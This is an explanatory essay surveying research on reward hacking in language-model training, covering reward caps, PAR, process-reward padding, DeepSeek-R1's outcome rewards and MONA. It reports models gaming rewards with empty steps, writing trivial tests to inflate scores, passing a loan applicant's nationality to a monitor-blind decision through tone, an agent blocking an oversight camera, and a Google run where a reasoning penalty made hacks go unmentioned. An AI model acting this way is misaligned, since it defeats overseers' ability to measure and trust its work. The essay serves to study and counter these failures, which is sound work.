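Suppose the chance that an answer from the base policy gets more than t undeserved points is 1/t², so about one answer in a million gets more than 1,000. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, raises its average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence from the base policy of only about 0.08. A model that gives answers with more than a million undeserved points once in 100,000 times also gains at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. Rarer and more extreme errors can therefore produce the same gain with almost no penalty,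 while the answers are no better than before. If the chance of an error fell exponentially, as e^(−t), the KL divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

In their model, a KL penalty works well when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. They doubt that real errors are independent, but the two reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of these models would overrate. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL of about 13. The catastrophic failure was therefore a theoretical possibility for these reward models, and the researchers had no evidence that it had happened in practice.

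Capping the reward for each answer prevents a model from greatly raising its average reward through rare, extreme answers. If rewards range from 0 to 5, giving hacked answers 1% of the time can add at most 0.05 to the average. Applying a bounded function to the average score doesn't help, because rare extreme answers can still raise that average with almost no KL divergence.

Changing the penalty is another option. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, a related measure, prevents unlimited reward inflation for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. The blog post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests limiting how many times more likely any one action can become.

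### Rewarding the chance of being preferred

Fu and colleagues' method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the score r of a new answer with the score r_ref of an answer the starting model gave to the same prompt. The reward is

σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Reward models usually learn to predict people's choices with this same formula. The reward is therefore the predicted chance that a person would prefer the new answer to the starting model's answer, much as the Go program SAI turns a lead in points into a chance of winning. An answer that scores the same as the starting model's gets a reward of 0.5, one that scores 4 points higher gets 0.98, and another 4 points add less than 0.02.

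PAR normally averages this reward over ten reference answers, though using one worked about as well. Subtracting the reference score matters more than the number of references. It centers the scores so that training starts near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest, and the model learns quickly at first. Without centering, the scores may start on a flatter part of the curve, and win rates were lower. A curve that started flat and then rose abruptly led to slow learning early on and reward hacking later.

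Fu and colleagues tested PAR on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. They trained it first on good example answers, then with a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), for one pass through about 33,000 examples. Their reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on a set of test instructions. The win rates below adjust for answer length.

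| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Score clipped to running mean ± one standard deviation | 0% | 3,096 |
| Log of a sigmoid, centered on a high reference score | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Score rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
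| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Without the length adjustment, the model trained on raw scores won 0.4% of its comparisons. Changing the reward model itself by averaging the weights of five models gave a length-controlled win rate of 60.7%, but changing it to separate quality from length gave 0% and, oddly, the longest answers of all.

Clipping probably failed because its limits rose with the model's scores. If the average score is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, the highest possible reward is 3. Once the model learns to score 5 on average, the limit rises to about 6, so the model can keep increasing its reward by hacking further. Fixed ceilings on the score, such as 5, reduced hacking in a separate test.

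The model trained with the log-sigmoid reward did slightly worse than the starting model, even though that reward has a fixed upper limit. The log-sigmoid levels off at a higher score than PAR because it is centered on a high reference score. It also has no lower limit, so a very bad answer can produce a huge negative reward. Either difference could explain the result.

### Steadier learning or less hacking

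Some of PAR's advantage may come from more stable training. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, then adjusts the language model according to how far the actual reward differs from the prediction. Very large rewards make prediction harder, and the critic's errors can cause erratic updates. Fu and colleagues found that these errors were smaller and steadier with PAR.

They also proved that PAR limits the variance of what the critic has to predict, but their bound is 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. With their γ of 0.999, the bound is a million. A more useful limit follows from the fact that PAR gives one reward between 0 and 1 at the end of each answer, so the variance of that reward can't exceed 0.25. The KL penalty adds some variance to this.

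The training curves show both hacking and instability. In the main experiment, the raw score kept rising while the win rate fell, as is usual in reward hacking. Fu and colleagues then trained four models on a second set of human preferences. Two of the larger models, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, went through a similar phase when trained with PPO on raw scores, but then their raw scores collapsed too. Successful hacking would have kept the scores high, so the collapse was a failure of learning. PAR prevented it in both models. Another of the four, Qwen3-4B-Base, did not collapse with raw scores, and PAR brought it little benefit.

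GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no critic. Instead, it generates several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If PAR mainly helps the critic, it should help less with GRPO, and it did. Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores, but ended at 62% with PAR. Gemma2-2B was stable with either reward, and Gemma2-9B showed mild reward hacking late in training with both. Qwen3-4B-Base finished slightly higher with raw scores (84%) than with PAR (81%).

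Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that much of PAR's benefit comes from a steadier critic. But GRPO also divides each difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, which can undo PAR's saturation. Suppose three answers score 6, 7 and 8 points more than the reference. GRPO turns the raw scores into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. PAR's rewards are all above 0.997, but GRPO's division turns them into −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00. Training therefore favors the highest-scoring answer almost as strongly as it would with raw scores.

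Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) used a version of GRPO without this division in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Testing PAR with that version would better show how much PAR reduces hacking when there is no critic to stabilize.

In theory, PAR should reduce hacking even with a perfect critic. The main experiment used a weak KL penalty (β = 0.005). Suppose a hacked answer scores 8 points more than the reference and an honest answer scores 4 more. At the theoretical optimum, training on raw scores would multiply the odds of the hacked answer over the honest one by exp(800), while PAR would multiply them by about 34. A hacked answer that the base policy almost never gives would therefore stay rare with PAR.

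The weak penalty also makes raw scores look worse than they need to. In a separate test without PAR, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the reward model's score but improved the win rate. Stopping training early also helps. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on the win rate of the best version saved during training, so a developer who could identify that version would gain little from PAR.

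PAR's practical advantage is that the choice of stopping point matters less. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second epoch, PAR's win rate stayed high, while the two best alternatives declined. For a developer who can't run frequent independent tests, giving up distinctions between very high scores seems worthwhile. A developer could also avoid the reward model by using direct preference optimization, which trains on the comparisons themselves. In the GRPO test with Llama3.1-8B, it reached about 74%, well above either version of GRPO.

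### The best reward within fixed limits

PAR's designers chose its curve by experiment. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead worked out the best reward between 0 and B. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the developer first commits to a reward for each answer and the model then responds as well as it can under a KL penalty.

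The best reward is provably all-or-nothing. An answer earns the maximum reward, B, if its utility to the user is above a threshold, and 0 if it is below. The threshold is the average utility of the model's answers once it has adapted to this reward. Making an answer more likely raises that average if the answer is better than average and lowers it if the answer is worse, so the developer should reward better answers as much as possible and worse ones as little as possible.

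In their example, the base policy answers a user's political question with a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1. If the developer uses these values as rewards, the trained model gives the neutral answer 23% of the time and the user's average utility is 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3, the model gives the neutral answer 69% of the time and average utility rises to 1.69. The threshold, also 1.69, lies between the user's values for the two answers, as the theorem requires.

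Exaggerating the preference overcomes some of the base policy's bias. But with only two answers, the developer could get the same result by keeping the true values and cutting β to a third of its value.

The choice of threshold matters more when there are several answers. Suppose three answers have utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and the base policy produces them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, again with β = 1. If B is 1, the developer should reward both of the better answers. This gives an average utility of 1.81, compared with 1.72 for rewarding only the best answer, which the base policy rarely produces. If B is 2, rewarding only the best gives 2.08, compared with 2.04 for rewarding both. A wider range of rewards therefore justifies a higher threshold.

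The theorem assumes that the reward model's score is the user's true utility, which rules out reward hacking. With a real reward model, a hacked answer that scores above the threshold would earn the full B. The protection comes from B limiting how far training can move the policy, since Wang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the base policy can grow at most in proportion to B/β. The all-or-nothing rule makes the best use of this limited change if the scores are right, but the theorem doesn't show how to choose B if they are wrong.

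### When a plain cap does worse than no shaping

Wang and colleagues tested their approach without retraining the language model. In their experiments, a reward model guides the choice of each word as the language model writes. They replaced the all-or-nothing jump with a sigmoid because the jump made rewards too sensitive to small score differences near the threshold. They compared this soft threshold with a plain cap, using the model Qwen3-8B and two ways of guiding it, Controlled Decoding and ARGS. These are the average scores from the reward model:

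| Reward | Controlled Decoding | ARGS |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Raw score | 3.10 | 3.26 |
| Plain cap | 2.96 | 3.29 |
| Soft threshold at the average score of sampled answers | 3.18 | 3.30 |
| Soft threshold at the level from the theorem | 3.37 | 3.40 |

With Controlled Decoding, the cap removed nearly all the benefit of guidance. Wang and colleagues explain that the cap treats excellent answers the same as good ones. The soft threshold at the average score is similar to PAR, which centers its curve on the starting model's answers. Raising the threshold to the average score the guided model will reach improved results further.

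But the same reward model both guided and graded these answers, so if a cap prevents an answer from earning undeserved points, it also lowers the answer's grade. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare ARGS's answers with those of the unguided model. When the guidance was strong, answers guided by raw scores had a higher average reward, but GPT-4 rated them as good as or better than the unguided model's answers less than 40% of the time. Answers guided by scores capped at 2 or 5 had a lower average reward but did consistently better in GPT-4's comparisons.

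The plain cap's poor result is therefore good evidence that it discards distinctions the reward model can make, but weak evidence that it produces worse answers. GPT-4 also favored the soft threshold, rating its answers at least as good as those from raw scores about 67% of the time. Counting ties as successes inflates this figure, because two equally good methods would also score above 50%.

### Hard caps and saturating curves

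A hard cap leaves scores below the limit unchanged and gives all outputs above it the same score. *GARDO* (2025) explains, for image generators, that training under a KL penalty keeps the relative odds of equally scored outputs the same as in the base policy, so hacks stay rare if the base policy seldom produces them.

A saturating curve such as PAR's always gives a higher-scoring answer a higher reward, even if the difference is tiny. When each answer has a definite score, the top answer to a prompt therefore stays the same, though a KL penalty can easily outweigh a tiny difference in reward. The choice between a saturating curve and a hard cap matters more with GRPO, which magnifies tiny differences. In the earlier example, a hard cap at 5 points above the reference would give all three answers the same reward, so GRPO would not favor any of them.

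When a model's actions have uncertain results, saturation can change which action training favors. With PAR, a guaranteed score 1 point above the reference earns a reward of 0.73. A coin flip between 8 points above and 4 points below has a higher average score but earns only 0.51 on average, so training would favor the guaranteed score. Below the reference, the sigmoid curves the other way and favors risk. A guaranteed score 3 points below the reference earns 0.05, while an even chance of matching the reference or falling 6 points short earns 0.25 on average. A hard cap also discourages gambles that could exceed it, but doesn't affect those that stay below it.

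A saturating curve also concentrates training on prompts where the model has not improved. Raising an answer from 1 point below the reference to 1 point above it adds 0.46 to the reward, while raising another from 3 points above to 5 points above adds only 0.04.

The level at which the reward flattens still needs to suit the task. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) sets this level using real images that have the desired attribute. Each extra point of score adds almost a full point of reward below this level and almost nothing well above it, so a generator gains little by scoring far higher than real images do.

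Both designs limit the reward a model can get from one answer. A program playing an Atari game can get around a cap on the reward for each event by scoring again, and a language model may be able to get around a cap on each reasoning step by adding more steps. A model that receives a single score for the whole answer can't collect extra reward this way.

### Correcting high scores instead of flattening them

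In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) agree that errors in scoring the top answers cause most reward hacking, but they try to correct those errors instead of ignoring the differences between those answers. They show that training can get close to the best possible result if the reward model ranks the best 10% of answers correctly, even if it misjudges the rest. A cap would discard the ranking within that 10%.

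A simple version of their model shows when a cap is worthwhile. Suppose the quality of the base policy's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward model's score equals quality except that it may rank the top tenth backwards. The average quality after training would be:

| Reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth ranked correctly, no cap | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Top tenth ranked backwards, no cap | 0.89 | 0.92 |
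| Cap at 0.9, with either ranking | 0.88 | 0.94 |

With the stronger KL penalty, the cap does more harm than the errors do. With the weaker penalty, high scores influence the model much more, and the cap does better than the backwards ranking. The errors in this example are mild because every answer in the top tenth is good. A cap would help more if some of the highest-scoring answers were nonsense.

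Zhang and colleagues use rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. A rubric score can't exceed 100%, so excellent and very good answers can tie. A language model therefore compares two very good answers and adds criteria that distinguish them. Training on the refined rubrics raised one model's win rate against a stronger one from 22% to 34% on health questions and from 37% to 50% on finance. The researchers used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the answers because they wanted to test how well the rubrics captured one judge's preferences, so the win rates don't show how much people would prefer the results. Training on the refined rubrics also raised scores on HealthBench, a separate health test based on experts' criteria, from 0.30 to 0.35.

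Other methods give suspicious information less influence without capping the score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains the reward model to discard features that don't help predict people's preferences. This resembles ignoring one channel, such as slick presentation, while keeping the others. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) down-weights an answer in training if a small change to the reward model's last layer would move it from above average to below average, or the reverse. This method won more comparisons than the alternatives in most of the paper's tests.

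Ackermann and colleagues' method, by contrast, steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in the model would cause a large change in the score. They argue that hacked answers often occur at such peaks. The method did better than a KL penalty in their experiments, though they don't show that it prevents a model from exploiting the reward model's consistent errors.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that reshaping the reward can't withstand overly aggressive optimization and should be combined with limits on how far the policy drifts. But Ackermann and colleagues note that some developers have stopped using KL penalties on tasks where fixed rules determine the reward, because the penalty slows training and may not improve the results. A hard cap offers less protection without a KL penalty. If a model has already learned a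 hack that reaches the cap, honest answers can at best earn the same reward as the hack, and no penalty pulls the model back towards the base policy.

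## Outcome-only rewards for reasoning models

When a maths problem has a known answer, a developer doesn't need a reward model. A short program can compare the language model's final answer with the correct one and give a reward of 1 or 0. This outcome-only reward ignores the reasoning that language models usually write out before they answer. A process reward scores each step of that reasoning, usually with a process reward model trained to judge whether a step is sound.

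Early results favoured scoring the reasoning steps over scoring only the final answer. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two kinds of feedback led to about as many right answers on school maths problems, but step-level feedback left fewer errors in the reasoning. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that a process reward model picked correct solutions out of many attempts more reliably than an outcome-trained one. That is a fairly easy test, because the model that wrote the attempts had not been trained to maximise the reward model's scores, as it would be in reinforcement learning.

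### Points for empty steps

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding a process reward improves on rewarding correctness alone. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO and measured its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. A right answer earned 5 points, and the process reward model added between 0 and 1 for each step.

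Training on correctness alone raised accuracy from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the process reward added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. The model had learned to write many short steps, some only a word or an emoji. When asked for the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it began with steps like "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. Later it added steps like "ready" and "nothing", which scored 0.12 and 0.13. The solution earned 146 points in total, so it must have had more than 140 steps.

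The process reward model rated "nothing" as a poor step but still gave it 0.12 points, so 42 empty steps are worth more than a right answer. The high scores for steps like "Understand pattern" may come from how Gao and colleagues labelled the training data. They had a language model continue each partial solution eight times, and counted the latest step as correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. A step that contributes nothing usually passes this test, because it doesn't stop the continuations from succeeding.

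As with clipped rewards in Atari, the total reward had no limit, and some common remedies failed. Standardizing the process rewards only delayed the collapse: accuracy was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five. Gao and colleagues also tried subtracting a fixed amount for each step and dividing the rewards by the number of steps. When they padded solutions themselves, both methods could still give the padded version a higher total than the original.

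### Clip and Delta

They then designed two rules that limit the total. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and cuts off anything above zero:

reward for step k = min(score_k − η, 0).

No step can receive a reward above 0, so no number of steps can add to the reward for a right answer. If η is 0.9, the step "Understand pattern" receives 0 and "nothing" receives -0.77. The subtraction is essential because a rule that only capped scores at 0.9 would still give every good-looking step 0.9, and padding would still raise the total.

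The second rule, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step:

reward for step k = score_k − score_(k+1).

There are two exceptions. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets no process reward, because the correctness reward already covers it. For a solution with K steps, the process rewards add up to

(score₁ − score₂) + (score₂ − score₃) + … + score_(K−1) = score₁.

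When the process rewards are added up, every score cancels except the first, which can't exceed 1. A solution with 500 steps therefore has the same maximum total under this rule as one with five. The process rewards from any step k onwards likewise add up to score_k, so the credit for a step depends on its own score and the final answer, but not on the scores of later steps.

These are the accuracies on MATH, both when the model always chose its most likely next token and when it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities:

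| Reward | Most likely tokens | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correctness only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Correctness + process reward (after one pass) | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Correctness + Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Correctness + Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Correctness + Clip, then Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Gao and colleagues compared the combined rule with correctness alone on five more models. With the most likely tokens, the MATH results were:

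| Model | Before training | Correctness only | Correctness + Clip and Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 24.9% | 30.6% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.0% | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 57.5% | 60.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 75.3% | 76.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.3% | 83.2% | 83.4% |

The average gain over correctness alone is about 0.4 points, and one model got worse. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so a score near 31% has a standard error of about 0.65 points. Gains this small could be luck. The results with random sampling are more convincing because all six models improved, by 1.2 points on average.

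In these experiments, a developer who ignored the steps and used only the correctness reward gave up at most about one point of average accuracy and avoided a failure that could reduce accuracy by 19 points. The developer also did not have to train a process reward model.

### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese developer DeepSeek also ignored the reasoning steps in a much larger training run. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a base model and learned without example solutions. It received one reward for accuracy and another for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places, and neither depended on the content of the reasoning. For maths, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For programming contests, a compiler ran the code on a set of tests.

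DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts brought it to 86.7%. The model's solutions became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. The padded solutions in Gao and colleagues' experiment were longer too, but extra length raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward only when it led to more right answers.

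DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks, whether for steps or for outcomes, because it had found that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper, gives two further objections to process rewards. A step is hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may not be good enough and human labelling doesn't scale. DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and it doesn't rule out that others could make them work in training.

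The longer version also documents hacking of a preference reward model rather than a process reward model. During training, the language model's helpfulness score rose while its results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. DeepSeek still needed a preference reward because the final DeepSeek-R1 had to write and converse well. It limited the damage by using preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

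The accuracy reward needed much less protection. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with a KL penalty weight of just 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The penalty therefore did little to keep the model near its starting point.

Outcome-only training rewarded only what affected the answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, it scored 24.7%, compared with 87.6% for the final DeepSeek-R1, which was also trained with examples and preference rewards. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly lowered coding performance in a test on a smaller model.

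### One score for a long solution

An outcome-only reward carries very little information about a long solution. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) says this sparsity makes it hard to assign credit to individual steps. If a 10,000-token solution ends in the right answer, training makes all of it more likely, including any mistaken steps. If an error in the last line makes the answer wrong, training also discourages the good work before it. Useful steps appear more often in successful attempts, so these errors in credit average out, but only over many attempts.

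The problem is worse when a model almost never succeeds. DeepSeek used GRPO with 16 answers per question. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries gets all 16 wrong about 85% of the time. The accuracy rewards then all equal the group's average, and the model learns nothing from them.

DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller models did not meaningfully improve AIME scores. DeepSeek blamed the models' limited capacity and their tendency to repeat themselves in long answers. But outcome rewards can work for small models. In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter maths model scored 22% on AIME 2024, compared with 8% for its standard version.

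If a stronger model already exists, a developer can avoid relying on sparse rewards by training on that model's solutions, which show the learner what to write at every step. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while one of the same size trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0%.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. An outcome-only reward gives this solution full marks. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in a 4-billion-parameter model that they had trained with rewards only for correct final answers. Sometimes the model tested a few examples and declared a general rule, or divided by a quantity without checking that it wasn't zero. In what they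 call Miracle Steps, the model abruptly produced the right answer after reasoning that didn't lead to it.

The model may have memorized some of these answers. When Mang and colleagues made it answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of flawed reasoning. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Either way, the outcome reward reinforces the shortcut as strongly as a real derivation.

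Leading models of 2025 also reached right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that their own model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary questions, because the researchers picked questions where a shortcut was available.

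Mang and colleagues' remedy was a new kind of process reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each training problem, and a small model learned to score solutions against it from 0 to 10. Adding more steps doesn't automatically raise the score, because it covers the whole solution. They then trained one model on these scores and another on correctness alone, and gave each up to 1,024 attempts at every AIME 2024 problem.

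| Problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts | Correctness reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Right answer with valid reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |

In the solutions Mang and colleagues analysed, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50. Slips that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to the longer, more detailed solutions.

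This is a far larger benefit than Gao and colleagues got from process rewards, but there are some reasons to doubt it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes, supplied the scores that the small model learned from, and judged which final solutions were valid. Human checks found that its judgements were fairly accurate and didn't favour the rubric-trained model, but the rubric scores were less reliable. Among right answers with a perfect 10, 17.6% still had flawed reasoning, so a model could exploit the scorer.

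The training may have been too short for that to happen. It lasted 200 steps, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero's lasted 10,400 with the same number of answers per step. Mang and colleagues say a fixed scorer may become less suitable as the model changes.

DeepSeek went back to scoring the reasoning in some cases. A proof has no final answer to look up, so an outcome check is little use for training a model to write proofs. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a language model to find errors in proofs and added a second check on whether those errors were real. It rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them. DeepSeek alternated between improving the checker and improving the writer, and used extra computation to label harder proofs without human help. The resulting model performed strongly on competition mathematics. This approach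 requires retraining the reward model, which DeepSeek had wanted to avoid with DeepSeek-R1, but the retraining helps the checker keep up as the writer improves.

There is little public evidence on what the leading developers do in 2026. Pan and colleagues' survey appeared that year but covers research only up to April 2025. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, find that process rewards are often better than outcome rewards for choosing among several attempts or guiding a search. Their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can do better and process rewards can lead to severe reward hacking. A developer can therefore train on outcomes and use a process reward model to pick the best answer after training, when the language model is no longer adapting to it.

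### Gaming the outcome check

Outcome checks can also be exploited. A model that guesses on true-or-false questions earns half the available reward on average, and it never gains by admitting uncertainty if the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. A program can pass a weak set of tests by recognizing the test inputs and printing the expected outputs.

DeepSeek used a language model to write programs that generated test inputs for 7,655 contest problems, including very large and deliberately awkward inputs. It then removed tests that known correct solutions failed and kept those that caught known wrong solutions. The remaining tests catch the kinds of mistakes in those wrong solutions, but a model in training may find other kinds.

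The check is even weaker when the agent can influence it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash write ten tests for a programming task and then write the program. A second model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the task they covered. The program's score was the share of Gemini's own tests that it passed.

Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both score 1 for correctness, and the program scores 1 on the easy tests but 0.6 on the thorough ones. The total is 2 with easy tests and 1.6 with thorough ones, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours easy tests. In the experiment, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had kept back.

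MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on the reward it gets straight away:

reward for an action = immediate reward + approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the outcome. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the action with all later rewards. In the example, MONA gives easy and thorough tests the same reward of 1, so training doesn't favour either. As with the cap at ten, the choice depends on the model's existing tendencies. Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same scores. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

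In a second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to describe an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and to base its decision on that tone. With MONA, it got about the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

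A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten application, but it never caught the change of tone. The penalty probably didn't cause the concealment, because the model still passed the information on through tone in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality. Such penalties remain a concern, however. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) warns that training against a monitor could lead a system to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

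The approval must not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decision that a frozen copy of the model then made, the hacking returned because the model learned to write in a tone that influenced the copy's decision.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and MONA discard opposite kinds of information. DeepSeek scored the outcome and ignored the steps, because a model can inflate a step score but can't change the correct answer to a maths problem. MONA uses a judgement of each step and ignores later outcomes, because the agent's earlier actions can affect how the evaluator measures them. Both methods drop the measurement that the agent can most easily exploit, which differs between tasks.

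MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one action, such as writing a program that recognizes the tests and prints the expected outputs. With Gao and colleagues' process reward model, MONA would still reward steps like "Understand pattern", though it would remove the incentive to keep going just to collect points from later steps. Delta also removes that incentive from process rewards, but it lets the final outcome affect every step.

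An evaluator can also discard only an action's later consequences. In a simple grid world, an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera was supposed to end the game after the first box. An agent that planned far ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval used in MONA less accurate, the agent had to plan a few moves ahead to do well, but they could still find a planning distance that let it do the task without learning to block the camera.

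The drawback of MONA is that an agent learns only plans that make sense to its overseer. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, top players at first thought its 37th move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to find it. Missing such a move in Go would have no benefit, because nobody can fake a win. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose potential for harm they considered limited, and recommended better monitoring first. They intended MONA for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

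## Keeping a model's written reasoning out of its reward

Farquhar and colleagues recommended trying better monitoring before MONA. For a language model, that often means reading its written reasoning, called the chain of thought. A model about to exploit a faulty test may write that it plans to do so. A developer could penalize the model for this, but Shah and colleagues warned that the model may then hide the plan and exploit the test anyway.

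A model's written reasoning is worth protecting because developers can learn things from it that they can't learn from the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls it a boon for safety researchers, although it isn't a complete record. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that monitors reading a model's reasoning did far better than those seeing only its actions and final answers. Models that reasoned at greater length were also easier to monitor. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe readable reasoning as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

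### Google's accidental penalty

Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that in one small training run at Google, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Google didn't use the run for any production model. The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

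| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| How often terms related to hacking appeared | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first two figures are relative changes. If 50 solutions in 1,000 had suspicious features at the start, 63 would have them at the end. The third is a share of the hacks, so it doesn't measure how often the model hacked.

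Suppose the model hacked 1,000 times in a batch of problems at the start, and that hacks rose in line with the suspicious features. It would then hack 1,260 times in a similar batch at the end. Unmentioned hacks would rise from 112 to 459, while openly discussed ones would fall from 888 to 801, or by about 10%. The 61% fall in vocabulary is much larger than that, possibly because the model wrote less about each hack. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown by about a quarter.

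Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scoring process could not see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused them to fall in the first run. The 26% rise is harder to attribute to the penalty, because reward hacking often increases during reinforcement learning anyway.

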